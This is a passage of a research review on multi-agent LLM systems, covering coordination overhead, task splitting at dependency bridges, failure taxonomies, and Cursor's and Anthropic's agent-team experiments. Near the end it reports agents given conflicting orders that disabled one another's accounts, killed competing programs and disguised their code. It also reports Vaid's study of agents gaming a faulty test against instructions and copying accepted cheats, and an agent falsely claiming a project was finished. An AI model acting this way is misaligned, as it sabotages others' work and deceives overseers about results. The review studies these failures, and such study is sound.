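| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 667 |
| Independent workers | 11.4 | 58% | 421 |
| Debate | 26.1 | 263% | 184 |
| Orchestrator | 27.7 | 285% | 173 |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 108 |

With a fixed token budget, an agent in the hybrid design can write only about a sixth as much per turn as a single agent. A formula fitted to these averages predicts that a team of ten would need 157 turns, which would leave about 31 tokens per turn. This prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, which came from teams of at most four agents.

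The same five overhead values apply to all six benchmarks, so we can't use them to tell whether the orchestrator wasted more turns on crafting than on finance, which would be the most useful comparison.

It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues say they matched the designs for reasoning tokens. Yet they report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the orchestrator design, with almost the same success rate (46.6% and 46.3%). Both statements can be true only if the second also counts other tokens, such as those the agents read. The teams may therefore have used more computation overall, which would make their losses on crafting look worse and their gains on finance less impressive.

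### Is there a ceiling at 45%?

Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Some such ceiling is plausible. Suppose a team repairs a fraction f of the single agent's failures and spoils a fraction b of its successes. If the single agent succeeds with probability P, the team's success rate changes by

f(1 − P) − bP,

which is zero when P = f / (f + b). A team that repairs 20% of the failures and spoils 25% of the successes breaks even at 44%. If better checks cut the spoiled successes to 5%, the team would break even at 80%. The ceiling should therefore vary with the task and the team.

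The 45% figure comes from an equation with 20 coefficients that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. In this equation, the effect of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P here is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the zero point anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

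The second number is uncertain. A coefficient this large would arise by chance 10.5% of the time, after allowing for the fact that results from the same benchmark tend to be similar and that there are only six benchmarks. If all the results were independent, the probability would be only 0.4%.

Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding because a related coefficient passes the stricter tests. But that coefficient shows only that systems score higher where a single agent scores higher, not that extra agents stop helping.

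The individual scores offer more direct evidence. These are the percentages of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair benchmark:

| Model | Single agent | Range of the four team designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 5 | 25 to 35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40 | 30 to 50 |
| GPT-5 | 65 | 55 to 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 45 to 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 55 to 70 |

The 45% rule fits 15 of 16 cases on this benchmark and the command-line one, judged by whether the best team design beat the single agent. The exception is GPT-5 on software repair.

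Luck could produce part of this pattern. Each score comes from only 20 problems, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The best of four teams can more easily beat a single agent that scored low by chance than one that scored high by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation for GPT-5 nano, because all four of its teams did much better than the single agent.

The benchmark averages fit the rule less well. Single agents scored below 45% on web search and command-line tasks, but adding an orchestrator barely raised the web search score and lowered the command-line score. Debate helped on office tasks even though the single agent already scored 63%. A task with a low score has room for improvement but may still be hard to divide. *TeamBench* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a test that strictly enforces each agent's role, also found that teams help when single agents struggle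 and hurt when single agents already do well.

### How well does the equation predict?

The equation explains about 37% of the variation in scores on results held out from the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

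The equation is better at choosing a design than at predicting a score. It picked the best of the five designs in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice, but those cases came from the same benchmarks used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues applied the equation to three newer models on web search, it picked the hybrid every time, and the hybrid was never the best.

They also conclude that teams suffer on tasks with many tools, but the evidence for this is mixed. Debate helped on the office tasks, which had 16 tools, while the orchestrator's worst result relative to a single agent was on crafting, which had only four. The coefficient they cite for the combination of efficiency and number of tools is negative. Taken by itself, this would mean that efficient designs do relatively worse as tools are added, and the most efficient design was the single agent. A task's need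 for many tools is therefore not enough reason to reject a team.

### What does "17.2 times" mean?

The best-known numbers in the paper are for error amplification, 17.2 for independent workers and 4.4 for the orchestrator. The 17.2 cannot mean that independent workers failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The single agent failed more than half the time, so the failure rate couldn't even double.

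Kim and colleagues use two measures. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent workers failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, and the reported ratios generally range from 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure uses the tokens in the agents' records to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, and the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of this kind.

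It is hard to tell what the trace-level estimate measures, because the paper describes it in words and gives no formula. Independent workers have the highest value, even though they don't coordinate and the paper records 0% coordination failures for them. They also took only 1.6 times as many turns as a single agent. In the equation, the estimate has no clear effect on success by itself. It is therefore poor evidence that an orchestrator prevents three quarters of errors, even though 4.4 is about a quarter of 17.2.

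The independent design is also an unusually weak comparison. Its manager joins the workers' outputs without reading them, so it doesn't vote, compare answers or discard wrong ones. This worked badly on most of these tasks, but independent workers with a competent manager could do much better.

### Dependency graphs and bridge edges

If the order of the work decides whether a split helps, a planner needs a way to find where to split it. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that treats a finished run as a graph in which each step is a point. An arrow goes from step i to a later step t if deleting step i from the agent's history would make its action at step t noticeably worse.

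A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph in two. Suppose an agent spends steps 1 to 5 choosing a supplier and steps 6 to 10 arranging a delivery. If the delivery steps need only the supplier's name from step 5, the arrow from step 5 to step 6 is a bridge, and a second agent could take over at step 6.

The saving comes from context. Assume that the record of each step takes up one unit. A single agent carries nothing at step 1, one unit at step 2 and nine units at step 10, which adds up to

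0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45.

If two agents do five steps each, each carries 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of its own history. The second agent also carries the supplier's name through all five of its steps, which adds 5. The total is 10 + 10 + 5 = 25.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a correct cut at a bridge never increases the total number of earlier items that a task's steps carry. After the cut, each step in the second half carries at most one item from the first half instead of all of it. The reduction grows with the length of the task. For 100 steps, the total falls from 4,950 to 2,500.

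The same arithmetic shows how quickly a poor division loses the advantage:

- If the second agent needs k results from the first throughout its work, the total is 20 + 5k. With two results it is 30, still a saving, although neither connection is then a bridge. With five results it is 45, the same as for one agent.
- If the second agent has to repeat three of the first agent's steps to understand the situation, it takes eight steps instead of five. The total is then 10 + 28 + 8 = 46, slightly more than for one agent.

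A bridge alone also doesn't justify a split. The three crafting steps form a chain in which both arrows are bridges, so the theory would allow three agents. But using three would reduce the context load only from 3 units to 2, and would add two handoffs. A split is useful when little information has to pass between the two sides and each side has enough work to justify another agent.

### Results on four benchmarks

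Yuan and colleagues built a system called SAIGE that tries to start subagents only at bridges. Each subagent looks up earlier results when it needs them, instead of receiving everything at the start. The team compared SAIGE with a single agent and three existing multi-agent systems, using two models and at most four agents. The benchmarks cover command-line tasks, whole software libraries written from a description, research reports, and everyday assistant tasks.

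| Model and task | Single agent | Three existing systems | SAIGE | Input tokens, single agent | Input tokens, SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, command line | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 | 475M | 501M |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, software library | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 | 1,408M | 1,282M |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, research | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 | 2,805M | 2,745M |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 | 189M | 185M |
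| GPT-5.6 Luna, command line | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 | 813M | 922M |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, software library | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 | 1,953M | 2,088M |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, research | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 | 3,023M | 2,891M |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 | 236M | 224M |

The existing systems always did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming work, while SAIGE roughly matched the single agent. SAIGE led by about three to four points on research and by 12 to 18 on everyday tasks. All the single agents scored above 45%, so these results also suggest that a 45% ceiling doesn't hold in general, although the benchmarks measure success in different ways.

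Counting only input tokens overstates SAIGE's savings. On research with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE read 60 million fewer tokens but wrote 20 million instead of 7 million. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the two systems cost about the same. SAIGE probably doesn't save much time either, because the parent agent waits while its subagent works.

Yuan and colleagues explain the results by how the steps in each task depend on earlier ones. A programming agent often needs something it read or wrote many steps earlier, while most steps in an everyday task depend only on the few before them. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because they show detailed dependencies for just one command-line run and one everyday task, and give an average number of bridges only for the everyday tasks.

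Newer models show a similar pattern in programming. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building apps, using GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, for GPT-6 Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests higher reasoning effort as an alternative to a team.

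### More agents and deeper hierarchies

Raising the maximum number of agents helped SAIGE only up to a point. These results are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the first row shows the single agent.

| Maximum number of agents | Everyday tasks | Input tokens | Research | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 189M | 51.5 | 2,805M |
| 2 | 62.5 | 165M | 51.2 | 2,578M |
| 3 | 69.3 | 172M | 55.0 | 2,694M |
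| 4 | 71.8 | 185M | 55.2 | 2,745M |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239M | 52.9 | 3,913M |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352M | 53.7 | 6,312M |

The everyday tasks had 2.82 bridges on average. Cutting at a bridge adds one piece, so a typical task has about four pieces. This fits the peak at four agents, since a fifth would have no natural piece of its own. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the research reports also peaked at four agents and Yuan and colleagues don't say how many bridges those tasks had.

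Letting subagents start their own subagents lowered scores. With four agents, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 with one level of subagents to 66.4 with two and 63.2 with three. On research tasks, it fell from 55.2 to 54.9 and then 52.2.

### The planner has to guess the graph

The full graph of dependencies between steps is known only when the work is over. Checking whether step 8 depends on step 3 requires deleting step 3 from step 8's history, which is impossible until step 8 has happened. A planner therefore has to predict where the graph's bridges will be, meaning the single links between otherwise separate parts of the task.

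After each step, SAIGE estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and the connection looks like a bridge, it starts a subagent for the work on the other side. When Yuan and colleagues made it fix the whole graph of steps in advance, its score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 68.9. Its score on research reports, whose structure varies less, hardly changed.

Even with this feedback, the predictions were often wrong. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on everyday tasks, SAIGE had an F1 score of 0.66. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted bridges that are real) with recall (the share of real bridges that the system predicts). If both were 0.66, about a third of SAIGE's cuts would be in the wrong place, and it would miss about a third of the right ones. TDAG, one of the existing systems, had a similar F1 score but scored only 59.9 on the tasks, so finding bridges can't account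 for all of SAIGE's success.

Missing a bridge is usually less harmful than cutting where there isn't one. A missed bridge leaves one agent with more of the work, while a wrong cut may leave a subagent without information it needs or waiting for a result that never arrives. Precision was also more closely related than recall to the score per token. A planner that isn't sure whether two pieces are separate should therefore usually leave them with one agent.

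In one command-line task, a hidden dependency led two agents to waste work. The agents had to build the game Doom for a simulated processor. The correct build settings depended on the simulator's memory layout, but the predicted graph left out this dependency. The build agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while the testing agent kept rebuilding the game and finding that it failed. If the build agent had known the memory layout, it could have chosen the right settings before the first build.

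### Who decides which agent does what?

A designer can assign largely independent pieces in advance or let the agents choose among them. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, described earlier, the self-organised group found far more flaws than the agents with assigned directories, but the two methods were about equally efficient within those directories.

The freedom to choose still seems to have helped, as the group's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The results also depended heavily on the model. A self-organising group found 266 flaws with Mythos Preview but only 41 with Claude Opus 4.8.

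Searching for flaws suits a loose group because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't damage another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game, where the pieces had to fit together. In 12 hours, 80 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while really sharing code. All the games were poor, and assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

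When agents can measure their progress, sharing discoveries can help more than adding agents. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. In another task, a team of four wrote a program of 1,957 bytes that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best of four independent agents needed 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution needed 2,461. In this task, every agent could tell whether an idea had helped by checking the program's size. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when there is no such measure or when little computation is available.

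*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) found a related pattern across eight benchmarks. Teams outperformed their strongest member by the most where they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect (a rank correlation of 0.90). On five sets of mathematics and physics questions, teams averaged 66.7%, while the strongest member scored 58.7% with the same amount of computation. The agents discussed whole questions, so the result is more about collaboration than about splitting tasks. But it suggests that a manager needs to recognise good contributions as well as receive them.

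Lattimer and colleagues ran the same ten agents on a benchmark called ProgramLab, either as one group or as separate teams, and changed nothing else. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, and which one was better depended on the task. A comparison that tries only one way of organising a team can therefore make a task look less suitable for splitting than it is.

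## What errors does working in parts add?

Some errors in a divided system come from the handoffs between agents rather than from any one agent's work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account but supplied the wrong kind of username, so the login failed. The phone agent could see which kind was required but didn't tell the supervisor, the supervisor didn't ask, and the task failed.

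Errors can also reach the final result in other ways. The cases below come from Cemri and colleagues, two 2026 posts by Lin, and a summary of an essay by the company Cognition, *Cognition / Devin*. Lin's posts, *Towards self-driving codebases* and *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, are about the coding agents of the software company Cursor. ChatDev is a system whose agents imitate the staff of a software company.

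| Error | Where it began | What reached the result |
|---|---|---|
| Vague brief | Cursor's instructions for building a web browser said "spec implementation" without setting priorities | Agents worked on obscure features that web pages rarely use |
| Duplicated work | Planners at Cursor ordered the same component without knowing about one another | One database contained three separate SQL packages |
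| Incompatible assumptions | In Cognition's example, two subagents built parts of one game separately | The bird and the background didn't belong together |
| Premature stopping | A lead agent at Cursor had to plan, supervise, review and merge all at once | It announced that the project was complete when it wasn't |
| Unverified result | ChatDev's agents checked that a chess program compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess | The program had bugs that appeared during play |

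### Fourteen kinds of failure

To find out how often such errors occur, Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent systems, which used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 for programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. Experts first read 150 records and grouped the failures they found into 14 kinds. The experts' labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

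A language model then labelled the full collection. Its labels matched the experts' 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. The 94% overstates how well the model detects failures because most kinds of failure are absent from most runs. If a run contains 2 of the 14 kinds, a judge that always answers "absent" labels 86% of them correctly.

The last column of the table is not from Cemri and colleagues. It marks whether an agent working alone could make the same mistake.

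| Group | Failure | Share of failures | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% | Yes |
| System design | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | No |
| System design | Repeats steps | 15.7% | Yes |
| System design | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% | Yes |
| System design | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Yes |
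| Misalignment between agents | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if it could ask the user |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifts from the task | 7.4% | Yes |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholds information | 0.9% | No |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | No |
| Misalignment between agents | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Yes |
| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | Yes |
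| Verification | Checks nothing, or only part | 8.2% | Yes |
| Verification | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Yes |

Only about 4% of the failures are of a kind that can't happen without a second agent, or 11% if every failure to ask for clarification is included. So the taxonomy mostly lists ways that agents fail whether or not they work in teams.

Dividing the work may still have caused some of the other failures. An agent may repeat a step because it can't see that another agent has already done it, and this would get the same label as a single agent forgetting that it had done the step. To measure how many failures dividing the work adds, researchers would have to label single-agent runs on the same tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that the labels also don't track how an answer changes during a run. A run can contain four failures, only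 one of which spoiled the answer, and the labels don't show which one.

### What the repairs achieved

Poor instructions and poor structure don't seem to explain most of these failures. Cemri and colleagues tried to fix both in ChatDev, and it still failed more than half the time on a set of small programs. It produced a correct program 25.0% of the time at first, and 34.4% after they rewrote the agents' role descriptions. In another version, work went back for revision until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that it had passed review, which raised the success rate to 40.6%.

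These percentages correspond to 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so luck could account for part of the gain. Even the best version failed on most of the programs. On school mathematics problems, a better prompt raised another system's score from about 85% to about 90% with GPT-4, while a new structure made no clear difference. The repairs were simple and used the models of the time. They show that rewording roles isn't enough, but they don't rule out better designs.

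### Do newer systems fail in the same ways?

Later studies report many of the same errors, although none repeats the original count with current models. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined agents that forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one case, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. These are single cases, so they don't show how common such failures are.

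Newer uses of agents also produce errors that the 14 kinds don't cover. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that act for different people and keep private information. It found that these conditions make some older problems worse, such as a task's scope changing when one agent delegates it to another. It also found new problems, such as an agent never discovering that another has the ability it needs, or discovering it only if the request happens to use the right words.

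There is also little evidence on how often agents clash over shared data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of Cemri and colleagues' runs for one type of clash and found none, so the rate of that type is likely below 0.61%. But those older systems mostly passed messages, whereas hundreds of agents now edit the same code, so a low rate in 2025 is weak evidence about the risk today.

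Precise failure rates are somewhat suspect. *MAESTRO: Multi-Agent Evaluation Suite* (2026), which is unrelated to the theorem prover Maestro, found that language models used as judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they see the same answer and definitions. It also found that failed runs often finish without any error message, so a developer who looks only for crashes will miss these failures.

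### Actions carry decisions

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), Walden Yan, a founder of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued that the errors have a deeper cause than poor messages. He wrote that every action carries implicit decisions, which lead to bad results when they conflict. He also wrote that agents should share their full records, not just individual messages.

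His example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. As *Cognition / Devin* retells it, one subagent misunderstands its subtask and builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game. The orchestrator then has to combine work based on two misunderstandings.

Sending both subagents the original request isn't enough in a real project, because the main agent has usually talked with the user, read files and tried things before it delegates, and all of that affects what the subtask means. Yan therefore wanted subagents to see everything the main agent saw. But he explained to jxnl.co (2025) that subagents working at the same time still can't see what each other is doing, so they may choose different visual styles, call different software functions or write the same code twice.

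Subagents don't report most of the decisions they make about details their briefs leave open. An agent that draws a pixelated pipe has chosen the style of the whole game, but it may report only that the background is finished. Suppose two subagents must match on ten such details and have a 90% chance of matching on each. If the details are independent, the subagents match on all ten only about 35% of the time. The planner can raise that figure by settling some of the details in advance, but it has to know which ones will matter.

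Yan instead proposed a single agent that does the work in one continuous sequence, so that every action can take account of all the earlier ones. For tasks too long for one context window, he suggested that another model compress the history. Compression can also lose details, just as a handoff can.

### Reading together, writing alone

Cosine, a rival company, replied in a marketing piece called *You Should Build Multi-Agents*. It called the Flappy Bird example a straw man and compared Yan's position to rejecting multi-core processors in 2005. The objection to the example has some merit, because a competent planner would specify the style of the game. But the processor comparison helps Yan more than Cosine, because programs that run on several cores still need careful rules about which core may change shared data, and mistakes in those rules are hard to find.

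LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared Yan's essay with Anthropic's account of its Research tool, published at almost the same time. Both treated the supply of context as the central problem, though they seemed to give opposite advice. Reading is easier to divide than writing, according to Plushcap's summary of LangChain's reply, and this difference explains much of the disagreement. Two agents can read different web pages without affecting each other, and a single agent can then write the report, but two agents writing parts of one program have to make compatible choices as they go.

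Cognition later moved towards this view. In April 2026, Yan's *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working* appeared with a post in which Cognition (2026) said it had built a few specific multi-agent flows into Devin. According to Cognition's blog, in the systems that work, "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that several agents may investigate, advise or review, but only one at a time makes changes.

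According to ZenML, Cognition's code reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase), and 58% of those bugs are severe. This suggests that a second agent is useful even when it writes no code. Judging how useful would require the number of false alarms and a count of the bugs the original agent would have found if asked to look again. ZenML also reports that Cognition's manager agents now handle week-long projects, and that models still have trouble communicating and delegating.

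### Twenty agents and one task list

Cursor set out to have hundreds of agents write code at once, which Yan had advised against. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the first setup, which went wrong. All the agents had equal status and shared a file that listed the tasks. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file.

The file had a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents kept the lock too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock.

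Cursor then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, and an update failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Since no agent was responsible for the whole project, work went on for long periods without progress.

Cursor split the work between planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which completed those tasks without coordinating with one another. *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the first version, which made the whole plan in advance and had to wait for the slowest worker. The next version gave a single lead agent nearly every duty. That agent paused at random, stopped starting workers, did the workers' tasks itself and claimed to be finished too early.

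In the final version, a main planner never writes code. It can hand part of the project to another planner, which is then fully responsible for that part. Each worker has its own copy of the code and returns a note covering its work, findings, concerns and any departure from the plan. A worker can use this note to report the kind of discovery the phone agent made. Lin reports that this system ran for a week and made up to about 1,000 changes an hour. The posts describe how engineers solved successive problems, but don't measure how much each design change helped.

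### The integrator that Cursor removed

An early version also had an integrator, an agent with a role close to a manager's. It checked every worker's changes and resolved conflicts before the changes entered the shared code. Hundreds of workers had to wait for this one agent, which would have had 3.6 seconds per change at 1,000 changes an hour. Cursor removed the integrator, and Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

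Removing that gate meant accepting some errors. When Cursor required every change to be perfect, a single typo could halt the whole system because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Under a looser rule, the number of errors stayed small and steady because other agents soon fixed them. Lin suggests a final repair pass before release. Accepting errors and fixing them later suits code, which agents can test and change again, better than a research report that someone will act on.

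The later post, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, expresses less confidence in the workers. Lin writes that they are bad at resolving conflicts and usually overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. A neutral agent now handles conflicting changes. This restores part of the integrator's role, but changes that don't conflict never have to wait for that agent.

### Seventy thousand conflicts

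Cursor tested its old and new systems by having them rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. It gave both the same models and the same amount of time. But in the runs with Grok 4.5 in every role, Cursor stopped the old system after less than two hours, while the new one ran for four.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between changes | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
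| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Main software packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system made 68,000 changes in its first two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace. Much of this activity was agents undoing and redoing one another's work, so counting changes would have overstated how productive the old system was compared with the new one. Its worst file had been edited by 1,173 different agents.

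The duplicated SQL packages came from what Lin calls split-brain design, in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. Cursor now tells planners to make the design decisions themselves and never to leave the same question to two branches of the plan. Agents also write their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to it. This responds directly to Yan's objection by making some of the hidden decisions visible.

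Duplicated work doesn't always lower the final score. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually produced a database that passed the entire test suite, but the old system's database took 64,305 lines of code and the new system's took 9,908. The extra code makes the old system's database harder to maintain, which the test results don't reflect. The new system had many improvements at once, including new software for storing changes and several kinds of review, so it's unclear from this test which of them prevented the conflicts.

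### Ten to eighty game builders

Anthropic's fantasy-game experiment, described earlier, varied the number of agents from 10 to 80. Larger teams got a smaller fraction of their proposed changes into the game, and the fraction fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Ten agents form 45 pairs whose changes could conflict, and 80 agents form 3,160, so some decline is to be expected unless the agents divide the files among themselves.

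Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview divided the files among themselves. To measure this, Anthropic calculated how much of each agent's files other agents had written, giving more weight to the files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The typical agent on these two models scored low, and agents on Sonnet 5 scored higher. Staying out of other agents' files is reasonable when the parts are separate, but it doesn't help the agents make the parts fit together.

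The instructions came in three versions and made little difference. The basic version told the agents to form teams. A second specified the teams, such as core programming, art direction and play testing, and a third appointed a chief executive to hand out assignments.

Assigned roles had little effect for Anthropic, while Cursor found that separate roles solved most of its coordination problems. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic changed only the prompt, whereas Cursor also changed what each agent could do and see, by keeping planners out of the code and giving each worker a private copy. An agent called the chief executive still has to know how to divide the work on a game. Games are also harder to judge than databases, and Anthropic attributes the poor results partly to the models' poor taste.

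### Identical agents make identical choices

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group could build anything impressive, more than half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

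Agents with the same model, instructions and tools differ only in what has happened to them so far, so they start out the same. If a planner asks five such workers to "find an interesting angle", they may all return the same idea. Five people would probably vary more.

The branch names suggest that even identical agents can't be relied on to make compatible choices, which was Yan's worry. Even if the other 12 agents all chose different names, two agents picked at random would have matched 35% of the time. Agents who should be exploring different ideas need to match far less often than that, while two programs that must use the same name for the same thing need to match far more often. A planner therefore has to specify what the agents should do differently and what they should do the same way.

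Agents that behave identically can also exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Contradictory orders caused worse trouble. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each to a different language, without mentioning the other agents. The agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, sometimes after locking the others out, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A planner that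 unknowingly gives two workers incompatible goals may therefore cause damage as well as waste effort. Telling the workers about one another would be an easy precaution.

### When one worker's cheating becomes an example

Workers that can see one another's output avoid some of these errors, but they can also learn bad habits from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with six models and about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test, so doing so was cheating. Honest agents could report the faulty test, or submit a correct solution that failed it.

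When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and, before submitting, could open a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so successful cheating looked like approved work, and honest code that failed the faulty test looked like a mistake.

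In the first round, 133 of 408 team agents (33%) cheated even though the file was empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. A planner that describes how a system accepts work may therefore unintentionally tell the workers that passing the check matters more than following the rules.

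Cheating then spread by example. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and agents that had learned to cheat also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A larger team is more likely to include at least one agent that cheats, which the others may then copy. If each agent cheats 7% of the time independently, at least one does so in 25% of teams of four and in 69% of teams of 16. In a team of 16 whose members can't see one another's work, about one agent cheats on average. If everyone can see one accepted cheat and 94% of the others copy it, about 15 agents cheat. Voting would then make things worse, because most of the votes would go to cheating answers.

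This is a serious objection to Yan's first principle, that agents should share their full records. A full record includes an agent's shortcuts as well as its decisions. Workers on separate pieces usually don't need it. A worker whose code has to call another's needs the agreed interface, not the other worker's attempts to pass a test. When workers do need a common log, removing a cheat from it seems better than labelling it, because rejection had only a weak effect. The planner can still warn the others about the faulty test without showing them how to exploit it, although Vaid's main results don't show whether such a warning would work.

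Isolation can also hurt performance, since the teams that shared discoveries about small digit-recognising programs did much better than independent agents. In that experiment, a shorter program that kept its accuracy was a real improvement, so it was useful for agents to copy a teammate's success. But Vaid's test was faulty, so the label "accepted" rewarded the wrong thing. Sharing output is therefore safest when the check is hard to cheat. In the SQLite experiment, Cursor graded the database with tests that the agents didn't know existed, and its staff read the code afterwards to look for shortcuts.

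## Which role needs the strongest model, and can the roles be learned?

The agents in a team can use different models, so a developer can pay for a strong model in the role that matters most and save money on the others. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that role in a system with one orchestrator and three workers. One worker searched the web, another wrote and ran code, and the third read files. All the agents used Qwen3 models with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

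The researchers changed the size of the workers, and also whether the orchestrator could reason at length before acting. These are the scores of an 8-billion-parameter (8B) orchestrator on the 165 questions of GAIA:

| Size of the workers | Orchestrator without long reasoning | Orchestrator with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.9% | 23.0% |
| 8B | 12.7% | 23.0% |
| 32B | 13.3% | 23.6% |

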